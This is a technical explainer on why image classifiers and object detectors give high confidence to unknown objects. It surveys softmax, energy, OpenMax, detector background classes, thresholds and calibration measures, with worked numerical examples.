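An unknown object gets a low score if its feature vector is short or points between classes. In the last row, the pattern fits cow less well than in the first, but the score is higher because the vector is longer.

First, training tends to spread the weight vectors out roughly as in this example, with similar lengths and even angles. Pearce and colleagues show that such an arrangement minimizes a regularized form of the training loss. It also leaves a large low-confidence zone between the classes where unknown inputs can land. To test whether the arrangement matters, they trained small networks on three MNIST digits with the last-layer weights fixed in various arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as the unknown inputs.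 All arrangements classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to adjust during training.

The second is filtering. A network learns to respond to whatever distinguishes its training classes, and an unfamiliar image usually has less of it or has it in odd combinations. Its feature vector is then shorter or points in an unusual direction. To check this, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, then fed it $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently in each class were noisy but recognizably digit-like.

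In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) traced how features shrink layer by layer. As they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the signal increasingly fell outside the directions that the later layers' weights respond to, and it weakened with each layer. The constants built into the network then determined most of the output. That output was close to the best guess possible without seeing the image, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. They found the same movement toward this guess across eight datasets. Their study mainly covers known classes in altered form, such as sketches or rotated digits, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how short an elephant's feature vector would be.

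### How much is overlap?

Since these tendencies only partly work, Pearce and colleagues tried to measure what goes wrong in the remaining cases. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on one of five datasets and used the other four as unknown inputs. They then compared detecting the unknown inputs by their softmax scores with detecting them using a statistical model of where the training images' feature vectors cluster. The second method flagged any input whose feature vector fell outside those clusters.

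If the second method catches an image that the first misses, its features do differ from the known ones, and softmax was confident in a place where no training data lay. They attribute that part of the shortfall mostly to extrapolation. Whatever the second method also misses, they attribute to overlap. In percentage points of AUROC, the results were:

| Trained on | AUROC from softmax scores | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
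|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The published table has 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC in that row and the average both require 10.7.)

Overlap lowers performance more than extrapolation on average, and much more for the three sets of colour photographs. Extrapolation lowers it more for the simpler grey pictures of digits and clothing. I would not rely too heavily on the exact split, because overlap is the remainder, so any flaw in the statistical model of the features inflates it. The extrapolation column also includes some known images that properly get low scores because they could belong to two classes, which makes unknown images harder to pick out.

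Networks pretrained on ImageNet did far better. After further training on one of five specialised datasets, such as satellite images or pictures of pets, they reached an average AUROC of 99.5% with the other four as unknown inputs, and almost no overlap remained. But pets and satellite images are easy to tell apart, and Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may do worse when the unknown images do not come from an arbitrary, unrelated dataset.

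The two accounts mostly describe different inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that ordinary training cannot stop a ReLU network from giving high confidence to some unfamiliar inputs, which matters for sensor faults and for inputs designed to fool the network. A photograph of an elephant in a field has ordinary pixel values, but the elephant may match cows on the features that the network uses, much like the dog that scored high for "truck" in the earlier example. Feature overlap better explains high scores for unknown objects of this sort, and the unchanged CIFAR-100 row in Hein and colleagues' table is consistent with this.

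### Newer and larger networks

The theorem does not automatically extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many current networks use. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows without limit on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

Layer normalization makes a bigger difference. This standard step in transformers rescales a layer's activations to a fixed average and spread, which removes most of the effect of multiplying the input by a large number. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. In small experiments, networks without it extrapolated in straight lines, while those with it soon levelled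 off. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained in a particular way, and they also show that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs. Even bounded outputs can give confident scores, since with two classes a difference of 7 between the logits gives a score of 0.999.

The claim about feature length has held up less well. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, found that large networks trained on ImageNet generally give unknown images *longer* feature vectors than known ones, the opposite of what earlier work had found on small datasets. In one example from a large vision transformer, known images of a class had an average length of 3.48, while images from five unknown datasets that the network assigned to the same class averaged between 5.26 and 5.92. The logit divided by length was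 lower for the unknown images, at 1.49 to 1.84 against 2.64. Multiplying the averages gives a logit of about 9 for the known images and roughly 8 to 10 for the unknown ones. As in the last row of the cow table, the unknown images fit the class less well, but their longer vectors made up for it.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, reviewed the conflicting findings and saw no consistent pattern. They argue that unknown objects can score highly because the last layer discards evidence. Each class has many weights near zero, because features that matter for other classes are irrelevant to it. Suppose cow's weights for three features are 1, 1 and 0. The feature vectors (3, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 8) then both give cow a logit of 6, although the second contains a strong response that no cow produces. In one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the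 most confident unknown ones, although their feature vectors looked quite different.

*CORE* (2026) reports related evidence from the part of the feature vector that the classifier does not use. This part tends to point in a direction typical of the predicted class in known images, but less so in unknown images. The average gap in cosine similarity between known and unknown images was 0.27 and 0.33 for two transformers, but only 0.05 to 0.09 for convolutional networks. A high score on an unknown object therefore need not mean that its features overlap with those of a known class, especially in transformers. Some of the difference between known and unknown objects is still present just before the last layer and is lost there. Pearce and colleagues' method would have attributed that loss to extrapolation.

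van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, point out that no later processing can separate images of known and unknown classes whose features overlap. They also studied training methods that make feature vectors shorter for known unknowns than for known classes. These methods did well on small benchmarks. On ImageNet, however, when the known unknowns resembled some of the known classes, the features of those classes shrank as well, and the network became worse at recognising them. For example, if dogs are a known class and wolves are known unknowns, pushing the wolves' features towards zero can shrink the dogs' features too. Giving the known unknowns their own output avoided this collapse.

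## What the score still tells, and scores proposed in its place

A softmax score can be badly wrong as a probability and still help separate known inputs from unknown ones, provided that the known ones usually score higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One of their networks, a classifier of handwritten digits, had a mean confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise, yet its confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

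Both can be true because the digits score even higher. Suppose five digits have confidences of 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.99 and 0.92, and four noise images have 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.83. The noise averages 0.91. The first four digits each score higher than all four noise images, and the last scores higher than two of them, so the digit has the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, or 90%. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all the noise, while a threshold of 0.985 rejects all of it and one digit.

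Hendrycks and Gimpel's other results show how little the average confidence reveals about the ranking:

| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Mean confidence on unknown inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
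| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The last row comes from a program that labels words by part of speech. Weblogs are unusually similar to newspaper text, and the ranking is not much better than guessing.

The score also helps to find mistakes on known classes. On CIFAR-100, a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one in 87% of pairs, even though the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 66%. Finding these mistakes is a different task from detecting unknown classes, and a score that is good at one can be worse at the other.

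### Maximum logit, energy and sigmoids

Softmax gives the logits (5, 2, 1) and (−5, −8, −9) the same confidence, 0.936, because it discards their overall level. The simplest way to keep the level is to skip the softmax and use the highest logit itself. A second option is the energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 and which uses all the logits:

$$\text{maximum logit} = \max_k l_k \qquad\qquad \text{energy score} = \ln \sum_k e^{l_k}$$

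(Energy itself has the opposite sign, so known inputs have low energy. Here a higher score always means "more likely known".) A third option is to give each class its own sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-l_k})$, which turns the class's logit $l_k$ into a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other classes' logits.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score | Highest sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
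| (5, 2, 1) | 0.936 | 5 | 5.07 | 0.993 |
| (−5, −8, −9) | 0.936 | −5 | −4.93 | 0.007 |

All three alternatives separate the two pictures. They are also closely related to softmax, since the logarithm of the confidence is the maximum logit minus the energy score. This difference is −0.066 for both pictures, so they have the same confidence. The energy score is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\ln K$, or 1.10 with three classes. The two are nearly equal when one class leads clearly.

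The maximum logit and energy scores differ from softmax confidence mainly in how they treat the other logits. A high second logit lowers the softmax confidence, raises the energy score, and does not change the maximum logit. Suppose a photograph of a cow beside a horse gives logits of (8, 8, 0), and a rock gives (3, −2, −2). The softmax confidences are 0.50 and 0.99, so softmax ranks the rock as more familiar, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly. But suppose an elephant gives (9, 8.5, 8) and an ordinary cow gives (7, 0, 0). Softmax correctly ranks the cow as more familiar, with a confidence of 0.998 against 0.51 for the elephant, while the maximum logit and energy wrongly rank the elephant higher.

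Which kind of error is more common depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares three architectures. Detection worked better on a ResNet-50d when the logits below the top one lowered an input's score, as they do in softmax, and on MobileNetV3 when they raised it, as they do in the energy score. On a Swin Transformer, the top logit alone worked best. There is no general reason to expect one rule to work best on every network, because cross-entropy does not fix the level of the logits.

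Training with sigmoids fixes this. Each output learns to be near 1 for its own class and near 0 for the others, so for a training picture of a cow, the cow output is penalised heavily if the logits are (−5, −8, −9) and only slightly if they are (5, 2, 1). Applying a sigmoid to the logits of a network already trained with softmax doesn't have this benefit, because it only reproduces the ranking by maximum logit. Even with sigmoid training, the only examples of "not a cow" are horses and sheep, so the cow output isn't trained to be low for elephants.

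*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared these scores on a network that classifies photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The unknown inputs were flowers, cars and textures.

| Method | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 41.5% | 48.2% | 77.5% |
| Energy score, same network | 40.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% |
| Network trained with sigmoids | 79.4% | 75.1% | 84.4% |

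An AUROC of 41.5% means that a random flower usually got a higher confidence than a random apple leaf. Switching to energy did not help, but training with sigmoids helped a lot and slightly raised accuracy on the leaves. This is one network on one task, but confidence and energy may typically fail on narrow tasks. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes that standard scores do worse when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, and that the usual benchmarks don't show this because their training sets are varied.

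### OpenMax

The scores above use only the size of the logits. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, proposed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also uses their pattern. A hammerhead shark, for example, normally produces fairly high logits for other sharks and large fish. An image with a high logit for "hammerhead" and low ones for its relatives is suspicious. OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
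2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (the largest 20 in the published tests). The curve turns any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, take the $\alpha$ classes with the highest logits. Reduce the logit of the class in place $i$ by the fraction $\frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}$ times its outlier probability.
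4. Add up everything removed in this way. The total becomes the logit of a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest score is below a threshold.

(The published formula has one minus the outlier probability in step 3. That would shrink the logits of typical images instead of unusual ones, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

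Let $\alpha = 3$, and let the average logits for cow be (5, 2, 1). The first picture in the running example has exactly these logits, and the second picture's logits are at a distance of 17.3 from them. Suppose the outlier probability for cow is 0 for the first picture and 1 for the second, and the outlier probability for horse is 1 for both. Sheep ranks third, so its logit does not change.

| Original logits | Revised logits (cow, horse, sheep, unknown) | Highest score |
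|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 5, 1.33, 1, 0.67 | cow, 0.95 |
| (−5, −8, −9) | −1.67, −5.33, −9, −6 | cow, 0.96 |
| (−5, −8, −9), with 10 added before step 3 | 1.67, 1.33, 1, 4 | unknown, 0.82 |

OpenMax needs positive logits for the leading classes. In the middle row, it measures the second picture as far from every cow, then shrinks a negative logit towards zero, which *raises* the score for cow. Adding 10 to each logit after measuring the distances makes them positive, and OpenMax then correctly rejects the picture.

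Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images generated to get high scores without resembling anything recognizable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and did very well on the fooling images. Bendale and Boult warn that an unknown kind of shark may be too close to the known sharks for OpenMax to reject it.

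Later work supports that warning. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compared softmax, maximum logit, OpenMax and two other methods on large sets of ImageNet classes. OpenMax performed better with networks trained on examples of things to reject. Most methods worked well when the test contained those same classes, but tended to do poorly on entirely new classes, especially in the harder tests.

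### Near and far unknown classes

Recent benchmarks separate "near" unknown classes, which resemble the known ones, from "far" ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the objects in CIFAR-100 are near, and house numbers and textures are far. The first three rows below come from *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026), which used ResNet-18 networks and scored each image by how unevenly its softmax scores were spread. The last row averages results that *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports for a ResNet-50 with the energy score.

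| Known classes | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.9% | 89.5% |

Near classes are clearly harder on ImageNet, slightly harder on CIFAR-10, and no harder on CIFAR-100. The left column is more relevant to the mislabelled animals described earlier, because an elephant among cows and horses is a near class. Genç and colleagues also tried three other training losses in place of cross-entropy. Some did a little better on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy was the most consistent.

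Even with an AUROC of 90%, a score can let through many unknown images. A common companion measure is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. For the ResNet-50 with the energy score, this share was 31% on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, where AUROC was 90.6%. On SSB-hard, a set of classes similar to the known ones, the share was 77%. Li and colleagues measured the same share for 14 ImageNet networks on three sets of unknown images and found averages above 60% for softmax, maximum logit and energy.

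### Do better classifiers detect unknown classes better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. On small benchmarks, where they trained on some classes of a dataset and held back the rest, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95. Across different architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

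They then improved the plain softmax baseline by training it better, with longer schedules, more varied image alterations and softened labels. With 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. Replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit added another 0.3 points on TinyImageNet and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. The result matched or beat much more elaborate methods, which suggests that some of the progress those methods had reported came from better training.

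Their explanation is that more accurate networks tend to be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign of a new class. This seems incomplete, since calibration on known classes doesn't constrain a network's confidence on unknown ones. It may matter more that an accurate network has learned more of the features that distinguish objects.

Later work has limited the finding. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on eight sets of unknown images, using 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in training recipe. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, and then declined slightly. Recipes that push accuracy higher, for example by blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the maximum logits, so the logits of known and unknown images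 overlap more. No score was best for every network. A developer who switches to a more accurate network therefore has to measure detection again.

Vaze and colleagues preferred the maximum logit because unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors, and softmax removes most of the effect of length. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, report that scores sensitive to this length do consistently well at large scale, while outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, performs poorly there. This is hard to reconcile with Cruz and colleagues' finding that large networks often give unknown images *longer* vectors. The choice of networks and test sets may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have settled the question.

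### The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the problem, because all these scores reflect doubt about which known label fits, not about whether any of them does. When they tried their example of cars, trucks and dogs on a small network, its confidences for dogs labelled "truck" had almost the same distribution as those for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. A much larger ImageNet network did no better on pictures of stripes, where every logit-based score they tried performed close to chance.

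One alternative is to compute the score from the features instead of the logits. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and again tested it on dogs. They scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the nearest class average in units of the features' usual spread. The AUROC was 53.7%. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because the network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

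In other cases the features do differ, but a developer can't know in advance which differences matter. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images to estimate roughly how well the two could be separated by someone who had seen the unknown classes. On near classes from ImageNet, the best practical score always did worse than this classifier. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set of unknown images often made results worse on another. Very large networks narrowed the gap slowly. With the largest network they tested, even the linear classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation.

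They also consider modelling the known data directly and rejecting inputs to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose known and unknown inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect model of the known data, this rule rejects values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 86%. Rejecting only high values gives 92%, because the unknown inputs lie on that side. A more accurate model of the known data can therefore be worse at detecting unknown inputs, and which rule is better depends on where those inputs lie.

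#### Replies

Published results collected by Pearce and colleagues show that classifiers are often less certain of the label when an object belongs to an unknown class. A score can rank objects usefully without measuring the right quantity, as long as it correlates with that quantity. The small classifiers that Li and colleagues used are also nearly worst cases, since a network trained on two or three classes learns few features. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, although some of the largest gains came from networks whose pretraining had included the supposedly unknown classes.

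Some reported failures also come from faults in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found an AUROC of 32.6% on a benchmark of scanned documents in which memos were the unknown class, but the network had been trained on memos. When Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%. In 19 properly built tests, however, a classifier trained on labelled unknown examples reached 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. This supports Li and colleagues' main point.

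The most direct fix is to give the network examples of "none of these". In Li and colleagues' test with keyboards and porcupines, this worked only for new classes that resembled the examples. Shah got far better results with an extra class trained on 1,600 pictures of miscellaneous objects. It detected flowers with an AUROC of 99.9%, and cars and textures essentially perfectly, although none of these test sets appeared in training. The two results are compatible because, when every known image is an apple leaf, almost any collection of other objects teaches the network what a leaf looks like. Shah did not test a sixth leaf disease, which would be harder to detect and might matter most to a grower.

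### What a threshold can deliver

A developer who has only images of known classes can choose a threshold that accepts 95% of them. The threshold will accept about the same share of future known images, provided they resemble the ones used to set it. The known images do not determine how many unknown ones it will accept. With the ResNet-50 and energy score above, the same threshold accepts 31% of iNaturalist images and 77% of SSB-hard images.

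The consequences also depend on how common unknown images are, which does not affect AUROC. Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 known and 1,000 unknown images and accepts 9,500 of the known ones. Unknown images then make up 3% of what it accepts if they are like iNaturalist and 7% if they are like SSB-hard. With 10,000 unknown images instead, these shares rise to 25% and 45%. When AUROC is below 50%, as with Shah's flowers, rejecting low scores tends to remove more leaves than flowers.

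A threshold also discards some known images, but with softmax confidence the loss is easier to accept because many of these would have been misclassified anyway. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reviews work by Xia and Bouganis, who found that many scores that detect unknown inputs better than softmax confidence are worse at separating right from wrong answers on known classes. Their own method, SIRC, keeps the softmax confidence and adds a second score. Across various test sets, it matched or beat softmax confidence alone at accepting only correct answers when some inputs were unknown.

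## How detectors score boxes, and what happens to unknown objects

Nearly all the regions a detector scores show grass, sky, walls or a fragment of something, so the detector needs a way to discard regions even when every object in the picture belongs to a known class. The classification head is the part of the network that turns a region's features into class scores. Dhamija and colleagues sort detectors into four groups by how this head handles regions that contain nothing of interest.

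### Classification heads

Suppose a region around an elephant has logits of 5 for cow, 2 for horse and 1 for sheep. The oldest design applies a softmax to the known classes only, so the elephant would score 0.936 for cow. OverFeat, an early detector, slid a window across the image and classified each position as if it were a complete picture. Even a window full of grass would be assigned to a known class. Because the closed-world assumption applied to every window, the design produced so many false detections that developers abandoned it.

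Faster R-CNN and most other two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify them, add a background class to the softmax, as does the single-stage detector SSD. If the elephant's background logit is 1, its cow score falls only to 0.92. If the background logit is 5, cow and background each score 0.48. This design still assumes that every region belongs either to a known class or to the kind of background found in the training images.

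RetinaNet gives each known class its own sigmoid. Several classes should be able to score close to 1 for the same region, for example when it shows a person sitting on a chair with a cat on their lap. All the scores can also be low, so RetinaNet can reject a region without a background output. But the elephant's sigmoid score for cow is 0.993, higher than with either softmax. As Dhamija and colleagues note, the open-space risk is generally unbounded with sigmoids too. The method still relies on the training images containing enough examples of what is not a cow.

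Early versions of YOLO, a family of fast one-stage detectors, multiply the class score by an objectness score. With an objectness of 0.9, the elephant's cow score is 0.9 × 0.993, or 0.89. YOLO's developers describe objectness as the probability that the region holds a *known* object, which would be the second factor that softmax lacks. Dhamija and colleagues found that objectness is also high for many unknown objects, and suggest reading it as "generic objectness". On that reading, the elephant should have a high objectness because it is an object, but multiplying by it still leaves the cow score high.

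DETR, a transformer detector from 2020, outputs 100 predictions per image, far more than most images need. It learns to label the spare ones "no object", an extra softmax class with the same limits as a background class.

Many later detectors use sigmoids instead of a softmax. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) tests four main detectors, of which only Faster R-CNN uses a softmax. RS R-CNN, ATSS and Deformable DETR, a successor to DETR, use sigmoids. Recent detectors also tend to combine the class score with an estimate of how well the box fits. This helps to rank boxes, but a box can fit an object very well and still have the wrong label.

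### Training the background class

During training, a region that overlaps an annotator's box closely enough takes that box's class, and the other regions serve as examples of background. Nobody checks what these background regions contain, so they can include objects outside the class list, like the unmarked elephant among cows in the earlier example. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, point out that training images contain many unknown classes as unlabeled objects. The detector learns to ignore these classes, but it gets no such training for classes that don't appear in the images.

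The background examples can outnumber the object examples by about 1,000 to 1, and Oksuz and colleagues think this keeps detectors from becoming drastically overconfident on unfamiliar images. They tested detectors trained on COCO with 45,000 images that contained known classes and 110,000 that contained none. For each image, they averaged the uncertainty (one minus the confidence) of the three most confident boxes. This separated the two sets with an AUROC of 94% to 95%. AUROC was above 99% on photographed house numbers, but only 84% to 86% on images of unlisted everyday objects. The test also scores whole images, so an image with three cows that the detector recognises confidently gets a low uncertainty whether or not an elephant stands among them.

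Adding background to the known classes still leaves the detector with a closed list of labels. Under the training rules, "background" is the correct label for any region without a known class, whether it contains an unknown object such as an elephant or only bare grass. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, give the example of a flock of sheep crossing in front of a car whose detector was trained only on traffic classes. If the detector confidently assigns the sheep to background, its output is the same as for an empty road.

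### Why a high background score does not remove a box

A detector that discards every region where background has the highest score could lose known objects, because background can outscore the correct class even for these, as Dhamija and colleagues explain. Suppose a half-hidden cow gets 0.55 for background, 0.35 for cow, 0.06 for horse and 0.04 for sheep. Discarding the region would lose the cow. Setting the background score aside and applying a threshold of 0.05 to each class keeps it, along with a second box labelled "horse" at 0.06. Huseljic and colleagues show a real case in which DETR gave a giraffe a slightly higher score for background than for giraffe, presumably because of a fence in the picture.

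Average precision, the usual benchmark metric, also rewards keeping low-scoring boxes, because correct boxes at the bottom of the ranking raise it and false ones there lower it little or not at all. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that average precision was highest with no score threshold for each of the five detectors they plotted. In Oksuz and colleagues' tests, ATSS returned an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image, compared with an average of 7.3 annotated objects.

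This practice causes problems when objects are unknown. If an elephant gets 0.90 for background and 0.08 for cow, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 still returns a box labelled "cow", even though background scored much higher. A user can remove that box by raising the threshold, but then the elephant has no box.

### A wrong label or no box

A detector without an "unknown" label can fail in two ways on an unknown object: it puts a known label on it or returns no box for it. The confidence threshold trades one failure for the other. Suppose the highest known-class scores for four elephants are 0.96, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08, and those for four cows are 0.98, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.25:

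| Threshold | Elephants with a known label | Elephants with no box | Cows with no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

No threshold makes the detector report an object as unknown. Whether a missing box or a mislabelled one is worse depends on the use. Someone searching a photo library for cows would rather have no box on an elephant than one labelled "cow". A robot that must avoid collisions may be better off with the mislabelled box, since it still marks an obstacle.

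The same score threshold also has different effects on different detectors. Oksuz and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to minimize an error measure that combines false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes. The best threshold was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and at those values both returned about six boxes per image. A shared threshold of 0.5 would have been too strict for ATSS and too lenient for Faster R-CNN.

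Developers tune such thresholds on images like those used in training. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee any particular miss rate when conditions change. In one test it reviews, a version of Faster R-CNN was trained on one set of street scenes and tested on another, and most of its failures were missed objects.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. One version limits how often the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are annotated objects. This rule only counts boxes and doesn't check where they are, so a "cow" box on an elephant can make up for a missed cow.

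*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors do not output a probability that a region is free of objects. The absence of a box therefore does not show how likely a region is to be empty, and there is no probability to calibrate unless one is derived from the confidence scores. For Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet, a probability derived this way had a calibration error of 0.99, close to the worst possible, on test regions of one size. Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the logits, reduced the error to 0.002 on those regions, but on regions of other sizes the error was about as high as before scaling.

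Scores for single pixels do not solve this. Suppose each pixel has a 99.9% chance of being free. Multiplying these chances gives a 37% chance that a region of 1,000 pixels is entirely free, and almost zero for a region of 10,000, although neighbouring pixels on a road are usually all free or all blocked.

### Calibration needs a rule for correct boxes

Even among known classes, a class score is not the probability that a detection is correct, because a correct detection needs both the right class and a well-placed box. Suppose "cow" is the right class for 95% of the boxes that score 0.95 for it, and 80% of the boxes with the right class have an IoU above 0.5. Then 76% of the detections are correct. If the rule required an IoU of 0.75, perhaps only half of the boxes with the right class would pass, and about 48% of the detections would be correct, even though their class score would still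 be 0.95.

The most common measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) uses. It is the expected calibration error from classification, with precision in place of accuracy:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|D_j|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\bar p_j - \text{precision}_j\bigr|$$

Here $D$ is the set of all boxes, $D_j$ the boxes in bin $j$, and $\bar p_j$ their average confidence. Two later measures also account for how well the boxes fit. Oksuz and colleagues' localisation-aware error (LaECE) compares confidence with precision times the average IoU of the correct boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues' version, LaECE₀, drops the IoU cut-off for counting a box as correct and compares confidence with the average IoU of all boxes, where a box that matches no known object counts as zero. Both measures average the errors of the individual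 classes, so that common classes do not dominate.

Suppose ten boxes labelled "cow" all have a confidence of 0.80. Eight are correct, with an average IoU of 0.75. One overlaps a cow with an IoU of only 0.40, and one is on an elephant.

| Measure | What confidence should equal | Value here | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | precision | 0.80 | 0 |
| LaECE | precision × average IoU of correct boxes | 0.60 | 0.20 |
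| LaECE₀ | average IoU of all boxes | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Kuzucu and colleagues prefer LaECE₀ because a fixed cut-off discards information. A box with an IoU of 0.48 is nearly as good as one with 0.52, but D-ECE counts it as wrong. *Beyond Classification* (2023) instead averages the calibration error over several cut-offs. Kuzucu and colleagues object that this can make the target contradictory. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a cut-off of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. With a confidence of $p$, the two errors are $1 - p$ and $p$, which add up to 1 whatever $p$ is.

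Fixed IoU cut-offs are especially awkward for tiny objects, such as the people in infrared drone images that *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) covers. Shifting a box sideways by two pixels leaves an IoU of 0.96 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but only 0.33 if it is four pixels wide.

#### Measurements

Kuzucu and colleagues measured 14 detectors on COCO and found LaECE₀ values between 10.6 and 34.4 percentage points, with Faster R-CNN at 27.0. They then used separate images from the same dataset to fit isotonic regression, which maps confidence to box quality with a curve that never slopes downwards. This lowered the values to between 6.7 and 8.9 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. For Deformable DETR, isotonic regression also did much better than methods that change the training.

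Different measures of calibration error can move in opposite directions. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted Deformable DETR's scores to minimize D-ECE, it fell from 12.8 points to 0.9, but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3. The threshold for including boxes can also reverse a comparison between detectors. RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of five detectors at the usual threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

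Huseljic and colleagues found a similar effect from the steps that filter a detector's raw output. On a test with two animal classes, Faster R-CNN was underconfident about the animals before duplicates and weak boxes were removed, and overconfident afterwards. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* also reports that calibration error depends on a box's size and position, and grows towards the edges of the image. A single calibration error figure for a detector can therefore hide large errors for some of its boxes.

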